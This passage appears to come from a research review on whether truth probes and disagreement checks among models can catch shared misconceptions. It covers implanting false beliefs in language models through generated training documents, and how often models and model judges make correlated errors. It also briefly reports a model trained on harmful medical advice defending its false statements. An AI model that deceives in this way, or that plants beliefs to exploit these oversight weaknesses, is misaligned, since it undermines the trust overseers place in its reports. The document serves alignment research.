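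Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to tell falsehoods the era accepted from those it rejected. This is close to a human-belief feature for the people of the past, and it was almost at right angles to the truth probe. An angle is weak evidence by itself, but here the scores and the model's behaviour also suggest that the two features are separate. The separation isn't complete, because the truth probe gave the old beliefs a score of 0.43, well above the average for false statements. The researchers also warn that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

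The experiment separates past beliefs from current ones, but it can't separate current belief from truth, because the statements count as false by today's standards. Some of the statements labelled true might also turn out to be false, as claims about the aether did.

Some kinds of training did move the truth feature. Training on harmful medical advice, which can make a model misbehave well beyond medicine, raised the scores of statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28 on the same scale. The model defended 56% of the false statements it had made. A longer procedure for training characters also raised the score of the old falsehoods, by 0.12. So even if a model has a truth feature separate from human belief, later training can bring the two closer together.

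### What happens when the model has learned a falsehood?

A probe that reads the model's beliefs will repeat the model's mistakes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true-or-false datasets and applied them to models' own answers. On the paper's interpretation, such probes detect belief, which can be wrong, and their readings were better at predicting whether a model would take back an answer than whether the answer was correct.

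In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately created false beliefs in models. Their most effective method was to train a model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that all treated a false claim as fact. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One model trained this way learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It used the wrong temperature in related tasks and mostly kept to it when challenged.

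The researchers then trained a truth probe on general knowledge and tested it on the original fact and the implanted falsehood for each claim. For most claims, the probe labelled the falsehood true and the fact false. They also trained an adversarial probe on 59 topics at a time, including other implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the topic left out. The first probe used Llama 3.3 70B, and the adversarial probe used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

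| Kind of implanted falsehood | Example | Did the ordinary probe take it as true? | Did the adversarial probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly | Not in three of five cases |
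| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Not the most blatant ones | Yes |

The first probe shows that a correct search can still give the disagreement check no candidate that disagrees with the others. The adversarial probe offers some hope, since most of the falsehoods left a detectable trace. But Slocum and colleagues caution that a trace doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the statement. The probe responded partly to how "normal" a statement seemed, and the generated documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text does. Training the probe also required other implanted statements that the researchers already knew were false.

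Real misconceptions differ from implanted ones in ways that could make them harder or easier to detect. They are often plausible, and implanted falsehoods were hardest to detect when plausible. They also appear in a huge variety of human writing. But the training text usually contains corrections too, unless nobody has discovered the mistake yet.

An ordinary probe's output can also reverse without any lasting change in the model. Slocum and colleagues got the same reversal by putting a persuasive account of the falsehood in the prompt, although the model often gave up the claim under pressure. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the output changed little when they prompted the same model to play a historical character. The difference may come from the prompts, since one argued for a specific claim and the other described a person.

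### Are stronger models more likely to have their own view?

Burns's prediction was about models far beyond human knowledge, but the probe experiments here used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Some evidence from written answers fits the first part of his prediction, that beliefs become more meaningful as models improve. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a model's answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it could predict the model's responses to new prompts. It predicted them well for highly capable models, and predictability generally rose with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models pass more checks of whether their stated beliefs are consistent.

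Consistency doesn't show that a model's beliefs are independent of people's. A model that always blamed cholera on foul air would be easy to predict and would pass every consistency check. Larger models don't seem to resist learning falsehoods either. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that implanting false facts works better as models grow, and giving a 32-billion-parameter model more time to reason hardly weakened the false beliefs. A more capable model could therefore have a clearer view of its own that is still wrong on the same questions as its training text.

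## Do separately built systems make the same mistakes?

Experiments since the 1980s have found that separately built systems fail together far more often than they would by chance. Such systems should be well suited to a disagreement check, because different people built them, often from different material. Their shared errors are also easier to count than those of features inside one model, because researchers can give several programs or chatbots thousands of questions with known answers and record how often they fail together.

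### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as N-version programming assumes. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

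Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

To test independence, suppose program i fails with probability pᵢ. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

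and the probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all the programs. Two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million inputs. There were 1,255. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than this total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if their failures were independent, we would expect less than one joint failure.

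About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The specification was not the cause. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee's theorem describes. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch one-off slips more easily than common misunderstandings, so shared faults are overrepresented among those that survive testing. The same could happen with candidate truth features, since trusted labels remove only the errors people know how to check for.

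Engineers were already using disagreement checks at the time. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Both designs are safe only if the two programs rarely make the same mistake. At most eight of the 27 student programs in the experiment failed on any one input, so a check across all 27 would have caught every failure. A check between only two of them could have missed hundreds of failures.

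### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. They said a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

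About five years after the experiment first appeared, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reported that Knight and Leveson's programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. It also found no evidence that the six-program experiment had tested independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test independence either, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. By then a NASA team had run 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in that work. He and Knight later co-wrote *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

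Cai, Lyu and Vouk still describe the correlation of faults as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, and Lyu was another of the original critics. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

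Knight and Leveson counted every joint failure, even when the programs' errors differed, reasoning that a system that stops has also failed to do its job. Mark Joseph objected that a redundant system gives a wrong result only if its programs make *similar* errors at the same time. If they all fail in different ways, the system can notice and stop. Joseph's definition of failure is better for a disagreement check, which is meant to stop for human review. But on a true-or-false question, two wrong candidate features always agree, so every joint failure is a shared error.

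Redundancy still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the majority vote would have failed on about 0.0001%.

More testing might not reveal shared faults. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They reason that people who write tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs. The same problem arises when labellers hold a misconception that the candidate features also reflect.

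### How often do language models give the same wrong answer?

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how interest in N-version programming has revived because language models can now write extra versions cheaply. The models are also separately built systems, and researchers have compared their errors on a much larger scale.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

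| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. Some pairs agreed almost completely. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

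*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement. The researchers gave 15 models 305 four-option questions and no internet access. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers attribute this to shared misconceptions, often prompted by an attractive wrong option.

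These percentages measure how often models choose the same wrong option when they are wrong on the same question. True-or-false questions have only one wrong option, so on them the figure is always 100%. For a disagreement check among truth features, the more relevant figure is how often the candidates are wrong on the same questions.

### Can a model's agreement with itself be trusted?

An easier check is to ask one model the same question many times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course had collected from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. One set of questions came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. The participants asked each question 50 times.

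On 77% of the GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was wrong in 48% of these cases, only slightly less than the 52% error rate of the model's most common answer across all the GPQA results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate, and 36% of the answers it gave at least 80% of the time were wrong. Some of GPT-4.1's consistency came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the model chose the same content on only 56% of them.

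Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three models from another company, Anthropic, on 46 of the GPQA questions:

| Anthropic model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures allow for each model's preference for certain option letters. The first two differences are statistically significant (p = 0.003 and 0.005), but the third is not (p = 0.07). All four models were wrong on six questions. Ding calls this comparison exploratory, and it involves very few questions. Some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the test itself, since a few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer listed as correct.

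### Are more accurate models more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company, or with the same basic design, tend to make more similar errors. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, even after accounting for these factors. On Helm, for example, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.

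They did not establish why, but point to research suggesting that different networks come to represent information in similar ways, which could cause the same mistakes. Flawed questions are another possible reason. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 2% of questions, and every model is marked wrong on those because it gives the true answer. These questions make up about 7% of the errors of a model that scores 70%, but 25% of the errors of a model that scores 92%. Two strong models would then appear to share many errors that are really correct answers.

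Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern among language models acting as judges. Each judge read two responses to a prompt and chose the better one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation was only 0.20 among five smaller models with published weights, which were right 66% of the time on average.

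Between a leading model and a smaller one, the correlation was just 0.07. It may seem to follow that the best partner for a leading model is a smaller one. These figures can be used to work out what would happen if a disagreement check compared two judges, one of which is a leading model that errs on 8% of pairs:

| Second judge | Its error rate | Error correlation | Both wrong | Flagged | Accepted answers that are wrong |
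|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| A smaller model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 35% | 5.5% |

The smaller model lets slightly fewer wrong answers through, but it sends over five times as many cases to a person, and the accepted answers are no more reliable. Most of the time when it disagrees with the leading model, the smaller model is wrong. Low correlation with the leading model therefore isn't enough to make a second model a useful check.

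Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify what made the leading models alike. Adjusting for how difficult each pair was for the smaller models barely changed the correlation. They also trained three small models further with a common reinforcement-learning method, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly instead of rising.

Differences in how models write may give a clue to how differently they fail. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's text helps a computer to compress another's. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is:

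[C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

When one text repeats patterns from another, the two compressed together take up little more space than one alone, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou adjusted for the characters each model tends to use by repeating the calculation on scrambled text. They then examined wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, using a measure of shared failure that runs from 0 at chance to 1. Model pairs with the most different writing scored 0.086, and pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167. Differences in meaning between the responses had almost no effect on this score.

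The relationship is consistent but modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. The measure also understates errors that all the models share, because Tieman and Markou based the chance level on how often the other 36 models picked the same wrong answer as each other. A wrong answer that every model tends to pick therefore counts largely as chance.

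### Does requiring unanimity work better than a majority vote?

In the Colombian law study, the most common answer among the 15 models had an accuracy of 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, because consensus does not provide it.

A disagreement check on the same answers does much better. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and all 15 were wrong on five. They disagreed on the other 205, which the check would have flagged. It would have accepted at most 100 answers, at most five of them wrong, whereas the majority vote gave about 48 wrong answers. Those five may not all reflect misconceptions. One question referred to a document that the models hadn't been given, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

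Two other studies allow the same comparison. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes by the formula for effective votes given earlier. Liu tested a panel of four models from different companies on mathematics and science questions. The counts in this table follow from the percentages in the three studies:

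| Panel and questions | Total questions | Wrong majority answers | Unanimous answers | Wrong unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues: 15 models, Colombian law | 305 | 48 | 95 to 100 | 0 to 5 |
| Kohli: nine models, pairs of sentences | 1,000 | 280 | 319 | 29 |
| Liu: four models, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 22 | about 425 | 2 |
| Liu: four models, GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 125 | 26 | 6 |
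| Liu: four models, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 542 | 480 | 143 |

The check would have caught about three quarters of the majority's errors on MMLU-Pro and at least nine tenths on each of the other sets. But it often flags most of the questions, and the accuracy of the answers it accepts varies widely. On the mathematics questions, 99.5% of unanimous answers were right, compared with 70% on MMLU-Pro.

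Having three possible answers also helped the check in Kohli's study. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, but they split between the two wrong answers on 22 of those, so the check would have flagged them. With only one possible wrong answer, all 51 would have passed unnoticed, and 15% of unanimous answers would have been wrong instead of 9%.

The Colombian data might also make unanimity look better than it is. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group collectively knows the answers. But if 15 models each picked one of the four options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The least accurate models in the study were right less than 60% of the time, and some of their correct dissents may have been lucky guesses. A lucky dissent still raises a useful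 flag, but a model that often guesses also raises many flags on questions that the others answered correctly.

Labels can sometimes improve on a plain vote without requiring unanimity. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a separate program to choose among three models' answers, using features such as how similar the answers were and how well each model usually did. On small test sets, it beat a majority vote by 8.1 percentage points and the best single model by 4.6. Kohli got much less from two simpler, established methods, one of which weights judges by their accuracy. They closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

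### How large is the floor of shared error?

Liu makes the strongest case for relying on agreement between models. On difficult competition problems, a panel of four models was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common of 32 answers from one model. Separately trained models often give different wrong answers, which makes the right answer easier to identify.

Agreement stops helping when the models all make the same mistake. Liu's formula for how often this happens uses three numbers measured on labelled questions: the models' average accuracy a, the correlation between their errors ρ, and the probability s that a model which is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. The model behind it works in three steps:

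1. Each question has its own probability p that a model answers it correctly. The values of p follow a beta distribution with mean a, and they are more spread out when ρ is high.
2. Each of the M models is right with probability p, independently of the others once p is fixed.
3. A model that is wrong gives the tempting answer with probability s and some other wrong answer otherwise.

With k = 1/ρ − 1 and b = (1 − a)k, the share of questions on which all the models give the tempting answer is:

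floor = s^M × [b/k] × [(b + 1)/(k + 1)] × … × [(b + M − 1)/(k + M − 1)]

Each factor after s^M is the probability that the next model is wrong, given that all the previous ones were. Suppose four models are 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, as Liu measured between models from different families. The first model is wrong 20% of the time. When it is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 58%. The third is wrong with probability 71% when the first two are, and the fourth with probability 78% when the first three are. All four are therefore wrong on 6.4% of questions, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent.

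If s is 0.5, they all give the same tempting answer on only 0.4% of questions. On true-or-false questions, though, s is always 1, so the floor is 6.4%. Much of the benefit Liu found comes from questions with many possible wrong answers, and candidate truth features don't have that advantage.

Across seven benchmarks, the predicted floor differed from the measured one by 0.9 percentage points on average. That is a good fit for such a simple model, although most of the floors were small. For one set of olympiad problems, the predicted floor was 2.2% and the measured floor was 4.0%.

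The floor was 0.4% or less on competition mathematics, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. In the GPQA cases, Liu found that the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. Liu attributes the high MMLU-Pro figure to its ten-option format, which supposedly leads models to pick the same wrong answer. This is hard to accept, because ten options give models more wrong answers to choose from than GPQA's four.

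The science figures may also depend on how Liu collected or graded the answers. The panel's consensus was right on 37% of GPQA questions, but Ding measured 63% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of the panel, on a sample of 48 questions from the same test.

### What carries over to features inside one model?

The experiments with programs and language models show that errors can coincide without copying or coordination. The possible causes, such as questions that are hard for everyone and misunderstandings that come naturally to people, could affect truth features just as much. Features of one model also have less opportunity to differ, because they all come from the same training text. If nearly all of that text repeats a misconception, every feature may reflect it.

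Liu's measurements seem to support the same conclusion. The correlation between errors was 0.47 for models from different families, 0.52 for models from the same family, and 0.68 for repeated answers from one model. The correlation for features of one model need not be even higher, because repeated answers are attempts by the same system to do the same thing, whereas two features can track different things. In the quirky models that Mallen and colleagues trained, the activations carried the correct answers and Bob's false answers at the same time. Two features in one model can therefore disagree more than two chatbots do, and we can't infer their correlation from these studies.

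The link between accuracy and similarity may not carry over to truth features either. Developers train chatbots to give correct answers, which pushes good ones toward the same output. A search without labels has no such target and might find features for the beliefs of very different groups. Filtering those features with trusted labels brings back some of this pressure, because it keeps only the ones that do well on questions people can answer.

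Unanimity is likely to protect less well against shared errors among features than it did among the models in the Colombian study. Those 15 models ranged in accuracy from 58% to 91%, and models that vary so much often disagree by chance. Candidate features that read the same activations and have passed tests on the same labels would probably disagree less. The check would then flag fewer questions needlessly, but it would also miss shared errors of the kind that chance disagreement sometimes exposed in the study.

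These studies also differ in what they count as an error. A benchmark marks an answer as wrong when it contradicts a key that people wrote, so the shared errors in these data are ones somebody has already corrected. In Kohli's study, the key was the most common opinion among 100 people. If those people and all nine models had made the same mistake, Kohli's method would have scored the models as correct.

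## What must differ among the candidates, and can that difference be produced?

A new candidate can catch a shared error only by giving a different answer on a question where the others are all wrong. Disagreement is easy to produce, even by flipping a coin, but it is useful only if it tends to coincide with the others' errors.

### When does another candidate help?

Adding a candidate makes the accepted answers more reliable only if the new candidate disagrees with the others more often when they are all wrong than when they are all right.

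To see why, suppose the existing candidates are all wrong on W questions and all right on R questions. The new candidate dissents on a fraction d of the W questions and a fraction a of the R questions. The system then accepts W(1 − d) wrong answers and R(1 − a) right ones, so the ratio of wrong to right answers becomes:

(W/R) × (1 − d)/(1 − a)

This is lower than the original ratio, W/R, exactly when d is greater than a.

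In the misconception model, every human-belief feature is wrong on the same 5% of questions, and each errs independently on 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, three such features are all correct on about 693 and all wrong on about 51.

| Candidate added to the three | Dissents when they are all right (a) | Dissents when they are all wrong (d) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
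|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 693 | 51 | 6.9% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 346 | 25 | 6.9% |
| Fourth human-belief feature | 10% | 1.7% | 623 | 50 | 7.4% |
| Candidate that is right on 60% of misconceptions and errs on 10% of other questions | 10% | 61% | 623 | 20 | 3.1% |

The coin flip halves the number of accepted answers but doesn't change the error rate. A user could get the same result by ignoring a random half of the questions. The fourth human-belief feature never differs from the others on a misconception, so it removes 69 right answers and less than one wrong answer. The last candidate also removes 69 right answers, but it removes 31 wrong ones as well.

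A candidate can be useful even if it is wrong on most misconceptions. If it errs on 10% of ordinary questions, it breaks even when it is right on about 8.5% of misconceptions and helps when it is right on more.

The added candidate doesn't have to be especially accurate overall either. One that errs on 30% of ordinary questions and is right on 60% of misconceptions has an overall accuracy of about 70%, compared with 85.5% for a human-belief feature. Adding it still lowers the error rate to 4.0%, though the system then accepts 505 answers instead of 744. How often a candidate disagrees with the others is also a poor guide to how much it helps. Of those 744 answers, the fourth human-belief feature disagrees with 70, the coin disagrees with 372, and a candidate that is also right on 60% of misconceptions but errs less on ordinary questions disagrees with 100.

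A majority vote needs the opposite kind of disagreement. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which combines methods for finding signs of new physics in particle collisions, breaks down the error of a vote like this:

error of the vote = average error of the voters − good disagreement + bad disagreement

In a majority vote, disagreement is called good when the majority is right and bad when it is wrong. Bad disagreement doesn't help the vote, because the majority overrules the correct minority. But in a disagreement check, one correct dissenter is enough to raise a flag. Techniques that improve a vote may therefore remove the disagreement that the check depends on.

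Tieman and Markou borrow a similar distinction from ecology. Functional diversity widens the range of things a group can do. Response diversity means that members doing the same job react differently to a disturbance, which protects the group from failing at that job. Candidate truth features all do the same job, so they need to react differently to a misconception, which is the disturbance in their case.

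### Which shared causes of error does each difference remove?

Researchers can vary candidates in several ways, and each of them removes some causes of shared error while leaving others.

| What differs | Shared cause of error it can remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | An accident of where the search started | A feature so salient that nearly every run finds it |
| Layer | A false answer that appears only in late layers, as the model prepares its output | An error present in every layer |
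| Prompt | A distraction in the wording, such as somebody's stated opinion | An error that appears under every wording |
| Search method | A method's own preference, such as PCA's for high variance | A feature that all the methods prefer |
| Examples used in the search | Gaps or imbalances in one set of examples | An error that none of the examples exposes |
| Text the language model learned from | A misconception common in one body of text | A misconception common to both bodies of text |
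| Whose belief the feature tracks | A mistake peculiar to one group | A mistake that all the groups make |

Changing the seed takes the least effort. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) describes research in which repeated training runs produced models with identical test scores but significantly different behaviour, sometimes when only the seed had changed. However, a new seed produces a different candidate only if the search can easily find several features, which was rarely the case when a prompt stated Alice's opinion.

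Changing the layer or the prompt can separate features that one search would confuse, as changing the layer did in the quirky models and the careful-professor prompt did in its case. Either change works only if the model computes a better answer somewhere.

Separate sources of information can produce a more reliable difference. In co-training, two classifiers label examples for each other. In the method's original form, each classifier sees a different set of inputs, and either set is enough to answer the question. For example, one classifier might read the text of a web page while the other reads the text of links pointing to it. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, show that two different learning algorithms can also supply the difference when there is only one set of inputs. They point out that one classifier can help the other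 only where it is right and the other is wrong, which is true of only some of the two classifiers' disagreements.

For the cholera question of 1840, this would suggest comparing a model trained on medical writing with one trained on records of deaths and water supplies. The second model might have reached an answer that no medical group believed. Changing the seed, layer, prompt, search method or examples affects only how researchers search a model. Such a change helps with a misconception only if the model has a feature without that misconception and the change happens to lead researchers to it.

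### Searching for a feature unlike the first

Burns suggested finding one truth-like feature and then searching for another that has low loss and is uncorrelated with the first. This works well when the first feature has little to do with truth, like the pleasantness feature that Schouten and Bloem found.

It works less well when the first feature tracks human belief, because human belief and truth are strongly correlated. Suppose half of the statements in a dataset are true, and people judge both true and false statements with 95% accuracy. If we write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1, the correlation between human belief and truth is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A search that required zero correlation with the first feature would therefore reject a perfect truth feature.

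It would instead return a feature that agreed with human belief on half the statements. That feature could be right on at most 55% of them, namely the half where it agrees with people and the 5% where people are wrong. The researcher would then eliminate it using trusted labels and be left with the original human-belief feature.

A looser rule that allowed a high correlation would also let in near-copies of the first feature. The researcher could instead require the two features to differ on a chosen set of questions and let them agree on the rest. Two methods from image recognition work roughly like this.

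### Training candidates to disagree

More than one rule often fits the same set of labelled examples. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and both would be right on every labelled photograph. They would disagree on a photograph of a cow in the desert.

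Their method, DivDis, trains several classifiers, called heads, on top of one shared network. All the heads must fit the labelled examples, but they must give different predictions on a second set of examples that has no labels. For heads f₁, f₂ and so on, training minimises the sum of three terms:

- fit: how badly each head predicts the labels
- dependence: λ₁ times the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled examples
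- balance: λ₂ times a penalty on any head whose overall mix of answers differs from an expected mix

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. The balance term prevents a head from giving one answer to every unlabelled example. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I(f₁, f₂) = sum over all pairs of answers of P(y₁, y₂) × log[P(y₁, y₂) / (P(y₁)P(y₂))]

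Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads recognise the animal, they always agree and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one head recognises the animal and the other the background, they agree on half the photographs and their mutual information is 0. If the second head recognises the animal but always gives the opposite answer, they never agree, but their mutual information is still 1 bit. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because exact opposites rely on the same feature.

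In their hardest test with birds, Lee and colleagues used labelled pictures in which waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds on land, and unlabelled pictures that also included the other two combinations. They scored each method by its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations it handled worst. DivDis, with two heads, scored 82.4%, while an ordinary pair of separately trained networks scored 34.8%. When the researchers could pick the better network of such a pair, as they do with DivDis's heads, the score rose only to 36.0%, which suggests that both networks had mostly learned the background.

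The researchers usually picked a head by obtaining labels for the 16 examples on which the heads disagreed most. A disagreement check would send those examples to a person but keep both heads afterwards.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method called D-BAT. It trains the first model in the usual way. The second must fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled examples. If the two models give "yes" the probabilities p₁ and p₂, the penalty for agreeing is:

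−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

When p₁ is 0.9, D-BAT's penalty is 1.71 if p₂ is also 0.9 and 0.20 if p₂ is 0.1. DivDis trains for independence, which means agreeing half the time when answers are evenly divided, whereas D-BAT trains for as much disagreement as the labels allow.

D-BAT greatly improved accuracy when a misleading feature matched every training label. In two of the tests below, each image paired a handwritten 0 or 1 with a picture of something else, and the digit was the misleading feature. The third test used tissue images from different hospitals.

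| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, unlabelled images of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress, beside a digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Car or truck, beside a digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Detecting cancer in tissue | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

In an experiment closer to a disagreement check, Pagliardini and colleagues trained sets of four models to recognise five kinds of object and tested them on images from a different collection. Ordinary sets often gave an answer with a probability above 0.9. With D-BAT, most of the combined probabilities were below 0.7, because the models gave conflicting answers. But none of the five answers was meant to fit those images, so any disagreement was useful. A question that prompts a common misconception does have a right answer, and the check needs candidates that disagree on such questions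 without constantly disagreeing on those that people answer correctly.

Later research has paid more attention to controlling disagreement than to increasing it. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) optimises the amount and direction of disagreement together with accuracy and calibration. It addresses subjective questions, where disagreement between human labellers often reflects real differences of interpretation. When labellers share a misconception, their labels give no sign that the models should disagree.

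*CoinRun* (2023) applied an algorithm called ACE to a video game in which a player trained by trial and error can learn the wrong goal. It calls success in one test environment "a good start" and expresses hope that the algorithm will work more widely.

### Which unlabelled questions would work?

DivDis and D-BAT both need unlabelled examples on which the competing features give different answers. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured how both methods perform as the spurious ratio changes. They define this ratio as the share of unlabelled examples on which the misleading feature gives the right answer. D-BAT worked best at a ratio of 0, where the misleading feature is always wrong, and DivDis worked best at 0.5. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and both methods approached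 chance as the ratio approached 1.

For truth features, ordinary questions have a ratio close to 1. If people are right about 95% of them, the ratio for a human-belief feature is 0.95. Suppose the first candidate is a human-belief feature and the unlabelled set is 1,000 ordinary questions. A perfect truth feature disagrees with the first candidate on 50 of them. A candidate that disagreed on all 1,000 would do better under D-BAT's penalty, as long as it still matched the trusted labels.

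DivDis has the same difficulty. If answers are evenly divided and a perfect truth feature agrees with a human-belief feature on 95% of questions, their mutual information is 0.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for an exact copy. A perfect truth feature would therefore receive most of the penalty that an exact copy of human belief would.

The ratio would be lower for a collection rich in misconceptions, but a researcher can deliberately build one only from misconceptions that somebody has discovered. Questions on which experts disagree with everyone else are easier to find, but they could lead the search to a feature that tracks what experts believe, including their mistakes.

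Using questions on which people have no opinion may not be enough to solve this problem. A human-belief feature should give probabilities near 0.5 on these questions, so its answers would be unrelated to the truth. But if the mutual information is computed from those probabilities, it is close to zero even between two copies of the human-belief feature, so the disagreement term in DivDis would not push the search toward a different feature. The researcher would also have to require the second candidate to be confident on these questions, and that requirement would steer the search away from human belief.

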